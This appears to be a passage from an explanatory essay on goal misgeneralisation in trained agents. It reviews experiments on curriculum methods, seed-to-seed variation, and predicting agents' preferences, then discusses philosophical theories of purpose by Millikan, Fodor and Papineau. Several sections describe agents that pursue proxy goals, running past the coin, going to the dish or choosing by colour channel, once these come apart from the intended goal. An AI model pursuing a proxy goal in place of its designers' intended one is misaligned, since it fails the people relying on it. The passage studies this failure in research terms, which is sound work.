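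With standard training, agents misgeneralised in the corner and keys environments until about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. In the dish environment, about 1% was enough to prevent this, so the 2% that was enough in CoinRun is not a general threshold. Agents that failed the tests still did well in non-distinguishing levels, and in the distinguishing ones they went to the corner, went to the dish or collected too many keys. This suggests they had learned the proxy and not simply lost their skills.

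The regret-based methods usually needed fewer distinguishing levels. In the corner environment, all of them generalised correctly when 1% of the levels were distinguishing, and some did so at lower rates. The best results came from ACCEL with an "oracle", a program that calculated the highest possible return in each level. This combination was robust in all three environments at every rate above zero, including 1 in 100,000. It was more likely to keep and copy distinguishing levels, so the agent met them much more often than it would have by chance.

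The oracle was possible because the grid worlds were small enough for a program to solve. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) explains that exact regret is intractable to calculate in complex environments because it requires the optimal policy. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues didn't use the oracle, they estimated the best possible return in a level from the highest return the agent had achieved there. An agent that always ignores the cheese in some maze may never achieve the best possible return there, so its estimated regret can be zero even when its true regret is large.

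This problem was most serious in keys and chests. Agents rarely earned high returns by chance in levels with few chests, so the estimates did not reliably identify those levels as the ones with the most regret. ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than standard training in this environment. Modifying levels seems to have worsened its results, because biased estimates guided the changes. Research on better estimates continues, for example in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026).

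*Dreaming in Code* uses a different criterion, learnability, which favours levels the agent solves sometimes but not always. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied whether this approach remedies goal misgeneralisation. It could miss the most important levels, because an agent that always goes past the cheese would never solve them.

Even the oracle could not help if the adversary had no way to find distinguishing levels. When the training mixture contained none, prioritised replay had none to replay, and the main version of ACCEL could not create any. Another version, which could move the cheese freely or change the numbers of keys and chests, found distinguishing levels and prevented the failure. It succeeded because the researchers had allowed those changes, but they did not have to tell the program what the proxy goal was.

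An agent could also do well on average but fail at particular cheese positions. In the corner environment, the researchers tested individual agents in one maze with the cheese in each of 122 positions. Agents trained with the more advanced methods generally succeeded at more positions, but some still failed at isolated ones. The theorem rules out such failures when training reaches the lowest possible worst-case regret, so these agents had not reached it.

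Longer training also helped standard agents a little. In the dish environment, when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing, they gradually stopped misgeneralising as training continued beyond 200 million steps. With fewer distinguishing levels, even 1.5 billion steps did not make them as robust as most regret-based agents were after 200 million. This fits the first theorem, since longer training can reduce ε but may not reduce it enough for very rare failures to matter.

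The dish experiments also tested inductive bias directly. The agent's input was a stack of grids, one marking the cheese's position and several identical ones marking the dish's. The extra copies gave the agent no new information and did not change the rewards. With one copy, standard training was fairly robust even when distinguishing levels were rare. With more copies, including the six in the main experiments, agents were significantly more likely to pursue the dish.

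## Do agents trained on the same reward agree where none of them has been?

Researchers can repeat a training run, changing only the random seed, the number that starts a program's random-number generator. A new seed gives the network different initial weights and usually gives the agent different training levels and random actions. Comparing the resulting agents in a state that none of them has visited is a simple test of how much the reward determined their behaviour there.

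### What agreement and disagreement show

Suppose several agents differ only in their random seeds and do equally well in training. If they act differently in an unvisited state, the reward did not determine what an agent should do there. But if they all act alike, the cause may be a shared inductive bias.

If a hundred agents in the corridor example start with second weights between −0.2 and 0.2, then after training every one of them goes right in the side room between 97.8% and 98.5% of the time. They agree this closely only because their second weights started close together. If the programmer had started all the second weights near −8, the agents would have agreed just as closely on going left.

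The test detects what D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. On unfamiliar data, the models' behaviour can vary from run to run. They distinguish this from a structural conflict, in which the training data favour a misleading clue and identically trained models should all fail in the same way.

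Fifty image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A classifier's accuracy on the ordinary images was a poor predictor of its rank on the pixelated ones.

The spread can be much wider. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On the kinds of sentence used in training, accuracy ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%. On pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first does not imply the second, it ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

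Agents trained on the same reward can also disagree in states they visited often, so disagreement does not show that a state was unvisited. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) describes a test called cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs in a cooperative game. In *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), agents from ten runs of one method played the card game Hanabi in groups of three. They averaged 23.98 out of 25 points with copies of themselves and 17.36 with agents from other runs, probably because each run had settled on its own conventions for what a hint means. The reward did not favour any one convention in advance, but once a run began to use one, the reward reinforced it in states that came up constantly.

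The choice of test states matters because, as *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, a policy may be consistent between runs on the paths it follows but vary widely elsewhere. A comparison along those paths would miss the variation. The seed also alters what an agent experiences, so one agent may have visited a state that another missed. The cleanest comparisons use situations that could not have occurred in any of the runs.

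### When agreement comes from the network

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) show in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* that agreement can be misleading. They trained 270 small Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to label strings of parentheses as true or false. One rule that fitted the training data was to check whether a string had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. Another was to check whether they were also properly nested. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, and every network reached at least 99% accuracy on strings of this kind. The researchers then tested the networks on strings such as ")(", which have equal numbers of each parenthesis but are not properly nested.

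All 60 one-layer networks trained with weight decay followed the counting rule, despite their different seeds and settings. They agreed because of their depth and the weight decay. Networks with two or three layers learned either counting or nesting from the same data, depending on their settings and seeds, while no one-layer network learned nesting. Anyone who had trained only the one-layer networks with weight decay might have attributed the counting rule to the data.

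Some one-layer networks trained without weight decay looked only at the first symbol of each test string and answered "true" if it was an opening parenthesis. This rule gets 75% of the training strings right, so the networks cannot have been using it on those strings. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule was left over from early in training, and that the networks had learned to suppress it on familiar strings but nothing in the data required them to suppress it on others. Behaviour in unfamiliar conditions is therefore not always an extension of what worked in training.

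A common guess is that agents adopt the simplest goal that fits, which could explain why separate runs agree. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a forum post, suggests that a goal such as "go to the end of the level" leaves more of a network's parameters free than "pick up the coin and go to the end". More settings of the network would then produce the simpler goal, so training would be more likely to find one of them. But which rule is simplest seems to depend on the network. In the parentheses experiment, weight decay pushed one- and three-layer networks towards counting and two-layer networks towards nesting.

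Networks can also agree about a state without having learned anything about it. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) studies agents that use disagreement among several networks to decide where to explore. If the agent has never received a reward, the networks may all predict zero everywhere, including in states they have no data about. The paper adds a different fixed random function to each network's output. Training can cancel these functions where there are data, but elsewhere they keep the predictions different. This makes disagreement a better sign of missing experience, but because the technique changes the agents, it cannot show why agents without the added functions agreed.

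### Colour or shape?

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek applied the seed test to the choice between a yellow gem and a red line. They first found that the agent in the original experiment saw the maze at such low resolution that a line disappeared from its view about half the time and a gem about a fifth of the time. Some of its apparent preference for the gem may have come from not seeing the line.

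They built a simpler maze, five squares by five, with no dead ends and with objects in pure colours. Training took about 40 minutes of computing instead of 40 hours, so they could train 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the seed. They tested each agent in the same 1,000 new mazes. The seed affected both the initial weights and the training mazes, but no training maze offered a choice between two objects, so reward never depended on that choice in any run.

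A trained agent needed about four steps to reach an object, while one moving at random needed 96, so the researchers could tell a change of preference from a loss of skill. Because agents heading for one object stepped on an invisible one about 20% of the time, the researchers counted reaching an object first in 80% of mazes as a full preference.

Most of the agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, and several had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. Most agents remained fully capable. If the intended goal was a line, whether an agent misgeneralised depended only on its seed.

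The explanation seems to be the way computers store colour. The agent receives three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue light. A yellow line shows up in both the red and the green grid, so an agent can learn to find it with either. If it relies on the green grid, a red line is hard to see and a yellow gem is easy to see, so it goes to the gem. But a green line is as visible as the gem and has the familiar shape. An apparent preference for colour or shape may therefore come from an arbitrary choice of grid.

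In the first experiment, the coloured backgrounds probably made some grids more useful than others. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on plain black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. Those that preferred the green line also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, as the explanation predicts, but this relationship accounted for only 56% of the variation.

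Another result does not fit this explanation. A red line on a black background appears in only one grid, so agents trained to reach it had to use that grid. They should all have made the same choice between a yellow line and a red gem, but about half went for each object, and the researchers could not explain why.

The largest experiment used a white line, which appears in all three grids. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach it and tested each in 11 settings with different pairs of objects. Agent-439, named after its seed, was the only highly capable agent that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Agent-2875 did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue. Agent-2505 had no colour preference and was highly capable in every setting.

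The researchers found these cases by searching a large set of results for unusual ones, but sampling error probably didn't cause Agent-439's preference. With 1,000 mazes per setting, the standard error of a measured preference is at most 1.6 percentage points. The frequency of such agents is much less certain, because one case in 512 is compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90.

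A handful of runs would usually miss an agent like this. If one run in 512 produces such an agent, five runs have about a 1% chance of including at least one, and a hundred runs have about an 18% chance. If ten runs all agree, up to 26% of further runs could behave differently, at a 95% confidence level. After a hundred runs that agree, the upper limit is still 3%.

### A consistent ranking of objects

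In the maze experiment described earlier, Brown and Young varied the goal instead of the seed. Each training maze had eight squares on a side, and the goals combined three colours with four shapes. The test objects also included a new colour, green, and two new shapes. Twelve of the 108 agents trained on a single goal. The other 96 were copies of these twelve, trained further with a red or black goal.

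Brown and Young score the objects and model the probability that an agent chooses A over B as the logistic function of A's score minus B's. Under this model, an agent that chooses A over B 73% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time, must choose A over C 88% of the time. The 24 scores must also account for choices between all 276 pairs of test objects.

The scores' 89.73% accuracy on held-out pairs, mentioned earlier, is an average over nearly 300 agents, including another 190 that trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. The average excludes pairs where an agent's choices were almost evenly divided.

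Shape usually influenced the scores more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

An earlier paper, *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ritter, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), found a similar bias towards shape in image classifiers. It tested 15 networks that differed only in their seeds on whether they matched an object to one of the same shape or one of the same colour. On average, the networks chose the shape match 63% of the time. All of them favoured shape, but the strength of the bias varied and had no clear relation to accuracy.

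Agents trained from different seeds can therefore have the same preference but differ in how strong it is. Even the direction of the preference doesn't hold for neural networks in general, since most of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents preferred the yellow gem to the red line. The size of the objects, their colours and the background all affect which features a network can easily use.

Brown and Young also found that agents keep preferences from earlier goals. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although the second-stage reward depended on neither feature. When two successive goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature and weakened learning about the new one. For example, an agent that moved from a red diamond to a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only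 on a red cross.

### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young's method for predicting these preferences, called latent policy gradients, replaces a network of 4.8 million parameters with a model that has ten adjustable weights, one for each colour and shape. It works as follows:

1. A list φ of ones and zeros records which features an object has. The object's value is v = φ · S·w, where w holds the ten weights and S is a table of saliencies. The saliencies determine how quickly the model learns about each feature and how far learning about one feature affects another.
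2. The probability of reaching a lone object, rather than running out of time, is the logistic function of its value.
3. For each stage of training, the method adjusts w to increase P + τ·h(P), where P is the probability of reaching the goal and h(P) is its entropy, which is largest when P is one half. The number τ represents how far the agents fall short of perfect performance.
4. The final weights of one stage are the starting weights of the next.

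With no second object in the maze, the adjustment stops when the goal's value reaches 1/τ. If the weights start at zero, the value of any other object φ′ is then

v(φ′) = (1/τ) · (φ′ · SSᵀφ) / (φ · SSᵀφ)

The table SSᵀ measures how similar the features are for the purposes of learning. In the simplest case, features do not affect one another, and each has a squared saliency. The fraction is then the sum of the squared saliencies of the features an object shares with the goal, divided by the sum for all the goal's features.

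Suppose that τ is 0.2, the goal is a red cross, and the squared saliency is 4 for every shape and 1 for every colour. The red cross is worth 1/0.2 = 5. A black cross shares only the shape, so it is worth 5 × 4/5 = 4. A red ring shares only the colour, so it is worth 5 × 1/5 = 1. The difference between the last two is 3, so when the agent reaches one of them, it reaches the black cross about 95% of the time, even though training never rewarded it for choosing one over the other.

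With the saliencies swapped, colour has 4 and shape has 1. The red cross is still worth 5, and the agent still reaches it 99.3% of the time in training. But the black cross is now worth 1 and the red ring 4, so the agent picks the ring about 95% of the time. Reward fixed the total value of the goal, and the saliencies determined how that value was divided between colour and shape.

The same rule explains the traces of earlier training. An agent whose training moves from the red cross to a red ring already values the ring at 1 because it is red, so the ring's value needs to rise by only 4. Four fifths of this increase goes to the ring shape and one fifth to red. The table below gives the value of each feature. An object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape.

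| Training | Red | Black | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 1.8 | 0 | 4 | 3.2 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 1.8 | 0 | 3.2 | 4 |
| Red cross, then black ring | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

After being trained on the red cross and then the red ring, this agent would choose a blue cross over a blue ring 69% of the time, even though its most recent goal was a ring. Training in the opposite order reverses the preference. When the two goals share no feature, as in the last row, order makes no difference to the weights. Brown and Young also found that order had a strong effect on their agents only when the goals shared a feature.

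The real saliencies were less tidy than in this example. Brown and Young fitted 57 parameters shared by all 298 agents. The fitted τ was 0.698, and the starting weights were slightly negative. With these values, the model predicts that an agent trained on a red cross will choose a black cross over a red ring about 89% of the time.

To test the method, they compared its predicted probabilities with the agents' actual choices, using an error measure that is zero for a perfect prediction. They also tried a version that used only the last stage of training, and a baseline that gave equal probability to reaching each object and to reaching neither.

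| Agents used to fit the model | Agents predicted | Error of full method | Error using last stage only | Error of equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three quarters of the training histories | The remaining quarter | 0.153 | 0.207 | 0.368 |
| One stage of training | Two stages | 0.185 | 0.264 | 0.378 |
| No second object in training | Second object in training | 0.154 | 0.190 | 0.366 |

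The last two rows are the most informative because they cover kinds of training that were not in the data used to fit the model. The method did almost as well on agents trained with a second object as on new agents of familiar kinds. Reward favoured the goal over the second object for the agents trained with it, but most of the test pairs still involved choices that reward had never compared.

A version that modelled all the stages as simultaneous had an error of 0.155 in the first of these tests, barely worse than the full method. So either the order of training explained only a small part of the overall variation, or the model did not capture its effects well.

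A few dozen numbers were therefore enough to predict much of the agents' unselected behaviour from their training history. Li and colleagues made predictions in another way, by examining their networks as they processed familiar strings. Networks that weighted the symbols in certain patterns usually applied the nesting rule to unfamiliar strings. Some of these patterns worked against the rule, so they helped predict its use but did not cause it.

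Early training can also have lasting effects without making the outcome unpredictable. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, an online post, groups variation between seeds with the lasting influence of early training, but acknowledges that the two might not occur together. Brown and Young found that early training had a strong influence, but they trained each agent only once, so their results don't show how much the seed matters.

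The shared model's success suggests that variation between runs did not outweigh the effects of the training goals. But the runs were not independent. The two-stage agents began as copies of the one-stage agents, so an unusual starting network could have affected every agent trained from it. Agent-439 also shows that a method can predict most agents well and still miss a rare one.

The experiments also used only one architecture, one learning algorithm and one kind of maze. The model assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, which suits objects built from a colour and a shape but may not suit more complicated goals. Brown and Young estimated the saliencies by watching similar agents choose between objects in mazes not used in training, because they could not have derived them from the reward.

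## Can a history of reward give behaviour a purpose beyond that history?

Brown and Young could predict which object an agent would choose, but that does not show that the choice has a purpose. According to one influential group of theories, a thing's purpose comes from its history. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. Animals have hearts today because earlier hearts pumped blood, not because they thumped, so the purpose of a heart is to pump. If a history of reward can give learned behaviour a purpose as natural selection gave hearts one, trained agents can act for a purpose. It is less clear whether that purpose extends to states the agent never visited.

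### Selected effects

A trait's selected effect is the effect that explains why the trait survived, and many philosophers identify this with the trait's function. In the general form given by Bergman (2021) in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, a thing is supposed to have a certain effect if its ancestors had that effect and this helps explain why their line persisted and spread.

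A thing's function in this sense can differ from what it usually does. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, gives the example of sperm. Hardly any of them fertilise an egg, but fertilisation is still their function, because the few that succeeded explain why the rest exist. Conversely, every blink moves the eyelashes away from the eyebrows, but animals blink because blinking covers their eyes, so Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, denies that moving the eyelashes in this way is a function of blinking.

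One trait can have a series of selected effects. The heart pumps blood, which circulates oxygen, which keeps the animal alive. The philosopher Karen Neander called the most immediate of these effects, here pumping blood, the trait's specific function. The heart has failed if it doesn't pump blood, but if oxygen doesn't circulate, the lungs may be at fault.

An effect can also keep something in existence without being its function. For example, a leak in a gas hose might persist because the gas poisons anyone who tries to mend it. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, mentions this well-known counterexample and follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea in limiting functions to effects with certain kinds of history, such as natural selection or learning from feedback.

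Fred Dretske had already made learning central to his theory of action. Suppose a bird's visual system enters a particular state whenever a red pellet is in view. The bird pecks at some pellets, finds them tasty and learns to peck whenever it is in that state. It learns this partly because the state occurs when red pellets are present. For Dretske, the state now represents red pellets, and pecking is an action controlled by something like a belief. An individual peck counts as an action if the state causes it through the connection that learning set up. By this standard, the bird would also be acting if it pecked at the first red bead it ever saw, although it would be making a mistake.

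### Butlin's account of trained agents

Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, learned to label pictures by comparing its answers with the correct ones. It meets the conditions, and its features have functions, but Butlin denies that it has a goal or is an agent. Its answer to one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next, so it cannot learn to give an answer for the sake of what follows.

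Reinforcement learning can give behaviour a purpose beyond its history of reward. In Q-learning, an action that brings no immediate reward can acquire a high value because it leads to a state where a large reward is available. Butlin argues that we can then explain some of the system's outputs by their contribution to reward over a whole episode, and that this gives the whole system a goal. The learning process must have been sensitive to the later consequences of the system's outputs, but the agent doesn't need an inner picture of the goal.

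Butlin treats a system's learning history as essential to whether it is an agent. If engineers used labelled examples to train a second network to copy every move of a reinforcement learning agent, he would not count the copy as an agent. But an agent trained by reinforcement learning is still an agent after its engineers freeze its weights, because its outputs still result from the right kind of learning.

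Butlin does not discuss unvisited states, and two of his descriptions of action have different implications for them. In the first, an output is an action if the system produces it because it has been through a learning process that is sensitive to later consequences. The corridor agent goes right in the side room because training raised its first weight from 0 to 4, and training raised that weight because going right led to reward, so the move is an action by this description. Butlin also describes actions as outputs "selected for their contributions to greater cumulative reward". No reward ever depended on a move in the side room, so the move is not an action if each output must itself have been selected.

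Even the more generous description does not cover everything an agent does in new states. The corridor agent whose second weight is −8 almost always goes left in the side room. Training made it slightly less likely to do so, so it goes left because of the programmer's starting value, not because of what it learned.

### The sceptical argument

The argument that unselected behaviour has no purpose can now be stated in full:

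1. A behaviour has a purpose only if selection or training kept it for one of its effects.
2. Training kept nothing that an agent does in an unvisited state for its effect there.
3. Therefore, nothing an agent does in an unvisited state has a purpose.

The first premise is the selected-effect theory. The second follows from the mathematics of training, since an unvisited state contributes nothing to any update. But "behaviour" can refer to a single act or to a general disposition, and the argument works only if the word means the same thing throughout.

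If a behaviour is a single act, the second premise is true, but the first denies a purpose to far too much. Each of this morning's heartbeats happened only once, and natural selection never kept it for anything. The same is true of every move a frozen agent makes in the familiar corridor. Selection and training can only keep things that last or recur, such as an organ, a disposition or a set of weights.

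If a behaviour is a general disposition, the first premise is more plausible, but the conclusion no longer follows. Training may have kept a disposition to go right because of its effects in the corridor, and the side room may be a new place where the policy exercises it. Similarly, a heart still has the function of pumping blood at an altitude that none of the animal's ancestors reached, even if it fails to pump it there.

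A sceptic can reply that training kept only a disposition to go right in the corridor. The training record fits this description as well as the broader one, so the disagreement is about how far the disposition extends.

In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Millikan distinguishes the logical consequences of what selection favoured from regular effects that are merely causal by-products. Her digestive system, she writes, was designed to digest french fries and chocolate mousse, although selection never favoured it for digesting either, because digesting them follows logically from what selection did favour. People also flatten the carpets they walk on, but that is a by-product and not what walking is for. If training kept a disposition to go right, then going right in the side room is like digesting french fries. If training kept only a disposition to go right in the corridor, then going right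 in the side room is a by-product of shared weights, like flattening the carpet.

### The hoverfly

Millikan's 1990 paper offers a way to decide how far a disposition extends, in response to a puzzle about rules that Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein. Anyone who can add has worked out only finitely many sums, and those answers also fit a deviant rule, "quus", which agrees with addition for small numbers and gives 5 for all others. Kripke asked what makes it true that a person means addition by "plus". The person's dispositions do not settle this, because people are also disposed to make mistakes.

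Millikan begins with a simpler rule-follower. A male hoverfly hovers in one place and darts after passing females. He does not fly straight at a female but turns so as to intercept her. Females are all about the same size and speed, so he can work from the image on his retina alone. If the image is at an angle A from the centre and moves at V degrees per second, he needs to turn by

A − V/10 ± 180°

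For an image at 60° that moves at 100° per second, this gives 60 − 10 − 180 = −130, or a turn of 130°. Millikan holds that making this turn is one of the fly's purposes even if no hoverfly has ever been in exactly that position, because the purpose follows from the general rule and the fly's present situation.

Now suppose that no image in the history of the species ever moved at between 500° and 510° per second. The past successes of hoverflies then also fit what Millikan calls the quoverfly rule, which is to follow the formula outside that range and do nothing within it. For an image at 60° that moves at 505° per second, the ordinary rule requires a turn of 170.5° and the quoverfly rule requires no turn. A rule that required any other behaviour in that range would fit the past successes equally well. In the version in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the rule requires the fly to destroy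 itself.

Millikan replies that the quoverfly rule does not explain why earlier hoverflies caught females, because we can explain their success equally well without the rule's exception. Similarly, a coat keeps its owner warm because it has a fur lining, not because it has a fur lining and is red. The purpose therefore comes from the rule without the exception, and that rule also covers the range that never occurred.

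She then changes the example so that every normal hoverfly has a blind spot for speeds between 500° and 510° per second. Their behaviour now fits the quoverfly rule perfectly. But doing nothing in the blind spot never helped any ancestor reproduce, so the flies still have the purpose of turning and fail to achieve it.

According to Millikan, learned purposes work the same way. A rat that falls ill soon after eating something avoids that taste from then on. If a rat falls ill after eating soap, avoiding soap becomes one of its purposes, even if no rat has ever eaten soap before and even if the real cause was an infection. A circus poodle rides a bicycle on purpose because its inherited ability to learn ways of getting dinner produced the skill, but it makes the audience laugh only by accident.

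The learning mechanisms in these examples themselves evolved by natural selection, whereas engineers choose an artificial agent's training algorithm. Butlin does not consider this an obstacle, because artefacts get their functions from their designers.

### When the network learns an odd rule

The corridor agent with a second weight of −8 closely resembles the hoverfly with a blind spot. Its policy amounts to "go right, except where the second feature is present". The exception made no difference to any training episode and comes from a number the programmer chose. By Millikan's reasoning, we should leave it out of the agent's purpose. This agent and the one with a second weight of 0 then both have the purpose of going right in the side room, but the first nearly always fails and the second nearly always succeeds.

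This would be true even if there were a pit on the right. Millikan accepts that fulfilling a purpose can be harmful, as when a hoverfly darts after a bird that would otherwise not have noticed him. But she also distinguishes proximal rules, which concern an animal's response to its immediate stimulation, from the distal rules they serve. The hoverfly's distal rule is to catch any female he sees. If the corridor agent's distal rule is to reach the right-hand end of the corridor, going right in the side room could satisfy its proximal rule but prevent it from satisfying its distal one.

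Millikan's reply is less helpful when the odd part of a rule contributed to past success. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents could find a yellow line by using only the green channel of the image. For an agent that did so, "head for whatever is bright in the green channel" describes how it found the line every time, so unlike an idle exception, it can't be deleted without losing part of the explanation. Millikan's method would make it the agent's proximal rule, with reaching the yellow line as the distal one. If the agent later heads for a green line, then like a hoverfly chasing a bird, it follows its proximal rule but fails to achieve its distal purpose.

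Sometimes neither of two rules is the other with an exception added, as with the counting and nesting rules in Li and colleagues' parentheses experiment. Either rule would fully explain a network's success if the network used it, so to choose between them we would have to find out which one it used. That depended partly on the network's design, so on Millikan's account inductive bias can help determine a purpose. Two networks with the same training record could have different proximal purposes because they succeeded by different means.

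Her argument also assumes that the ordinary rule is simpler than its rival. She acknowledges that this depends on a distinction between natural properties and artificial ones assembled from unrelated pieces. The geometry of motion makes this distinction fairly easy to accept for hoverflies, but the properties that seem natural to people may not be the ones that explain a neural network's success. For example, the brightness of one colour channel is an odd way to describe a goal, but it worked well for finding one.

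Millikan's reply therefore refutes the sceptic's general claim. If selected effects give behaviour its purpose, some behaviour in unvisited states can have a purpose. The reply does not show that the designers would recognise that purpose.

### Flies, black dots and coins

In *Against Darwinism*, Fodor raises a problem that deleting idle exceptions does not solve. Frogs snap at flies, which they see as small black dots. If all the black dots in a frog's surroundings are flies, snapping at flies and snapping at black dots bring in the same food. Fodor asks which of the two natural selection favoured.

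The question depends on the difference between selecting something and selecting for a property. Someone who selects elephants also selects animals that live in Africa, but may have selected them for their big ears. Fodor argues that when two properties always occur together, which one was selected for depends on what would have happened if they had occurred separately. He considers two things that might settle this. One is the selector's intention, since a gardener who chooses flowers for their market price is not selecting for large roots, even if the flowers with the largest roots sell best. The other is a general law about which traits win. But natural selection has no intentions, and Fodor doubts such laws exist because a trait's value depends so heavily on circumstances. Being green, for example, helps an animal hide only if its background is green.

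Fodor remarks that being selected for is a lot like being reinforced. The frog's situation corresponds to that of the CoinRun agents, which ran past the coin to the end of the level once the two came apart:

| | Frog | CoinRun agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the behaviour follows | A small black dot | The way to the right-hand end |
| What it reached in the past | A fly | The coin |
| Why that mattered | Food | Reward |
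| What separates the two | A pellet flies past | The coin lies in the middle of the level |

In training, every agent that touched the coin had also reached the right-hand end. If a history like this does not determine what the agent's movements were for, then they had no definite purpose during training either, even in the states where reward was shaping them. Moving the coin only makes the ambiguity visible, because the agent can no longer touch the coin and reach the end at the same time.

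The agent's choice shows which disposition it has, but not what its earlier behaviour was for, because a disposition can differ from a purpose, as it does in the hoverfly with the blind spot. The sceptical argument is therefore wrong to separate unfamiliar states from familiar ones. If an ambiguous history deprives behaviour of a purpose, it does so in both.

### What the reward was for

Unlike natural selection, reinforcement learning involves a programmer with intentions. The reward program is also a mechanism with a known structure, which may help to settle what would have happened if the coin had not been at the right-hand end. Fodor discusses the philosopher Elliott Sober's example of a sieve with round holes that sorts pebbles. All the round pebbles happen to be red, so only red pebbles get through, but the sieve sorts them by shape. Fodor agrees that the sieve's structure settles what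 would happen to a round green pebble. Similarly, if the coin had been elsewhere in training, CoinRun's reward program would have rewarded an agent for touching the coin and not for reaching the end wall.

This suggests that the purpose of the agent's movements was to reach the coin. But a second program could give the reward for reaching the place beside the end wall, whether or not a coin is there. In the original training levels, both programs would give the same rewards at the same moments, so with the same random seed they would produce agents with identical weights. If an agent's purpose is whatever its reward program checks for, the first agent's purpose is to reach the coin and the second's is to reach the wall. When both run past a coin in the middle of a level, the first would then be failing and the second succeeding, although they make the same moves.

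Defenders of historical theories accept consequences of this kind. Butlin agrees with others that a perfect replica of an adult human, formed by chance in a swamp, would not be an agent at first because it would have no history of learning. But the two CoinRun agents show that a purpose based on such a history can set a standard of success in unvisited states without helping to predict what the agent will do there.

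### High and low answers

Papineau replies to Fodor that we should look at the conditions that make a behaviour succeed, not at those that trigger it. A frog gains nothing by catching a speck of dirt, so its snapping is for catching flies. But it also gains nothing from a fly it fails to swallow or digest, so by the same reasoning the purpose could be food, nutrients or reproduction. To settle on flies as the purpose, Papineau uses Neander's idea of a specific function. If the frog catches a fly and cannot swallow it, the fault is not in the system that aims the tongue.

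In CoinRun, this again favours reaching the coin as the policy's purpose. The policy itself only has to move the character until it touches the coin, and if the reward program then crashed, the policy would not have malfunctioned. However, Bergman doubts that specific functions give a unique answer. The frog has no other system for avoiding poisonous insects, so perhaps the purpose of snapping is to catch flies that are not poisonous.

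Neander herself chose black dots. Bergman explains that she thought it strange to say a frog is in error when it snaps at a pellet, because its visual system is working as it should. A CoinRun agent that runs past the coin is likewise working as it did in every successful training episode, which supports the view that it was always heading for the right-hand end. But this reasoning has no obvious stopping point either, because the pattern of light on the frog's eye is an even more immediate trigger than the dot, and a pattern of pixels is more immediate than the end of a level.

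A story by the philosopher Paul Pietroski challenges Papineau's view. Simple creatures called kimu acquire a mutation that attracts them to red things. They climb hills at dawn to see the red sunrise and so avoid the snorf, predators that hunt at dawn and are bad at climbing. Approaching red things has no other benefit. Papineau's theory therefore implies that the state that red things produce in a kimu represents the absence of snorf, while Pietroski thinks it obviously represents red.

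Papineau answers that what the kimu's state represents depends on what else the kimu can do. If the state only ever triggers this one response, it can reasonably be said to represent safety. If the kimu also used the state to find apples and avoid blood, only redness would explain its success in all these tasks. The same reasoning would apply to artificial agents. Training that uses one internal state for many different tasks could narrow down what the state is for. For an agent trained only on CoinRun, there is just one kind of success to explain.

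### Is the indeterminacy harmless?

Bergman suggests that some of these questions have no answer, and that this is not a defect in the theory. The frog's state may have several contents: a dark moving thing, a fly and food. He notes that philosophers cannot agree which answer a good theory should give, and argues that real indeterminacy best explains their disagreement. In the 2021 paper he compared this indeterminacy with the vagueness of words such as "tall" and "bald". Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, concludes that the two are probably different phenomena but still defends the indeterminacy.

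He emphasises that the indeterminacy is limited. The history of frogs supports only a few candidates, and pellets are not among them, because catching pellets never helped a frog to survive. The CoinRun agent's history likewise supports touching the coin, reaching the right-hand end and earning reward, but not falling into lava. Millikan also accepts some indeterminacy, for example over whether the frog's state concerns a fly or nutrition, but considers it local and thinks it leaves most purposes quite definite.

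Leaving the content indeterminate is reasonable in a theory of what frogs represent, because all the candidates lead to the same flick of the tongue in a frog's normal surroundings. But in a CoinRun level with the coin in the middle, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end require different moves. If the agent's purpose is indeterminate between the two, there is no fact about whether it failed by its own standards when it ran past the coin. It still failed by the standards of designers who wanted it to collect coins, and Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation uses only the designers' standards.

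### Spandrels

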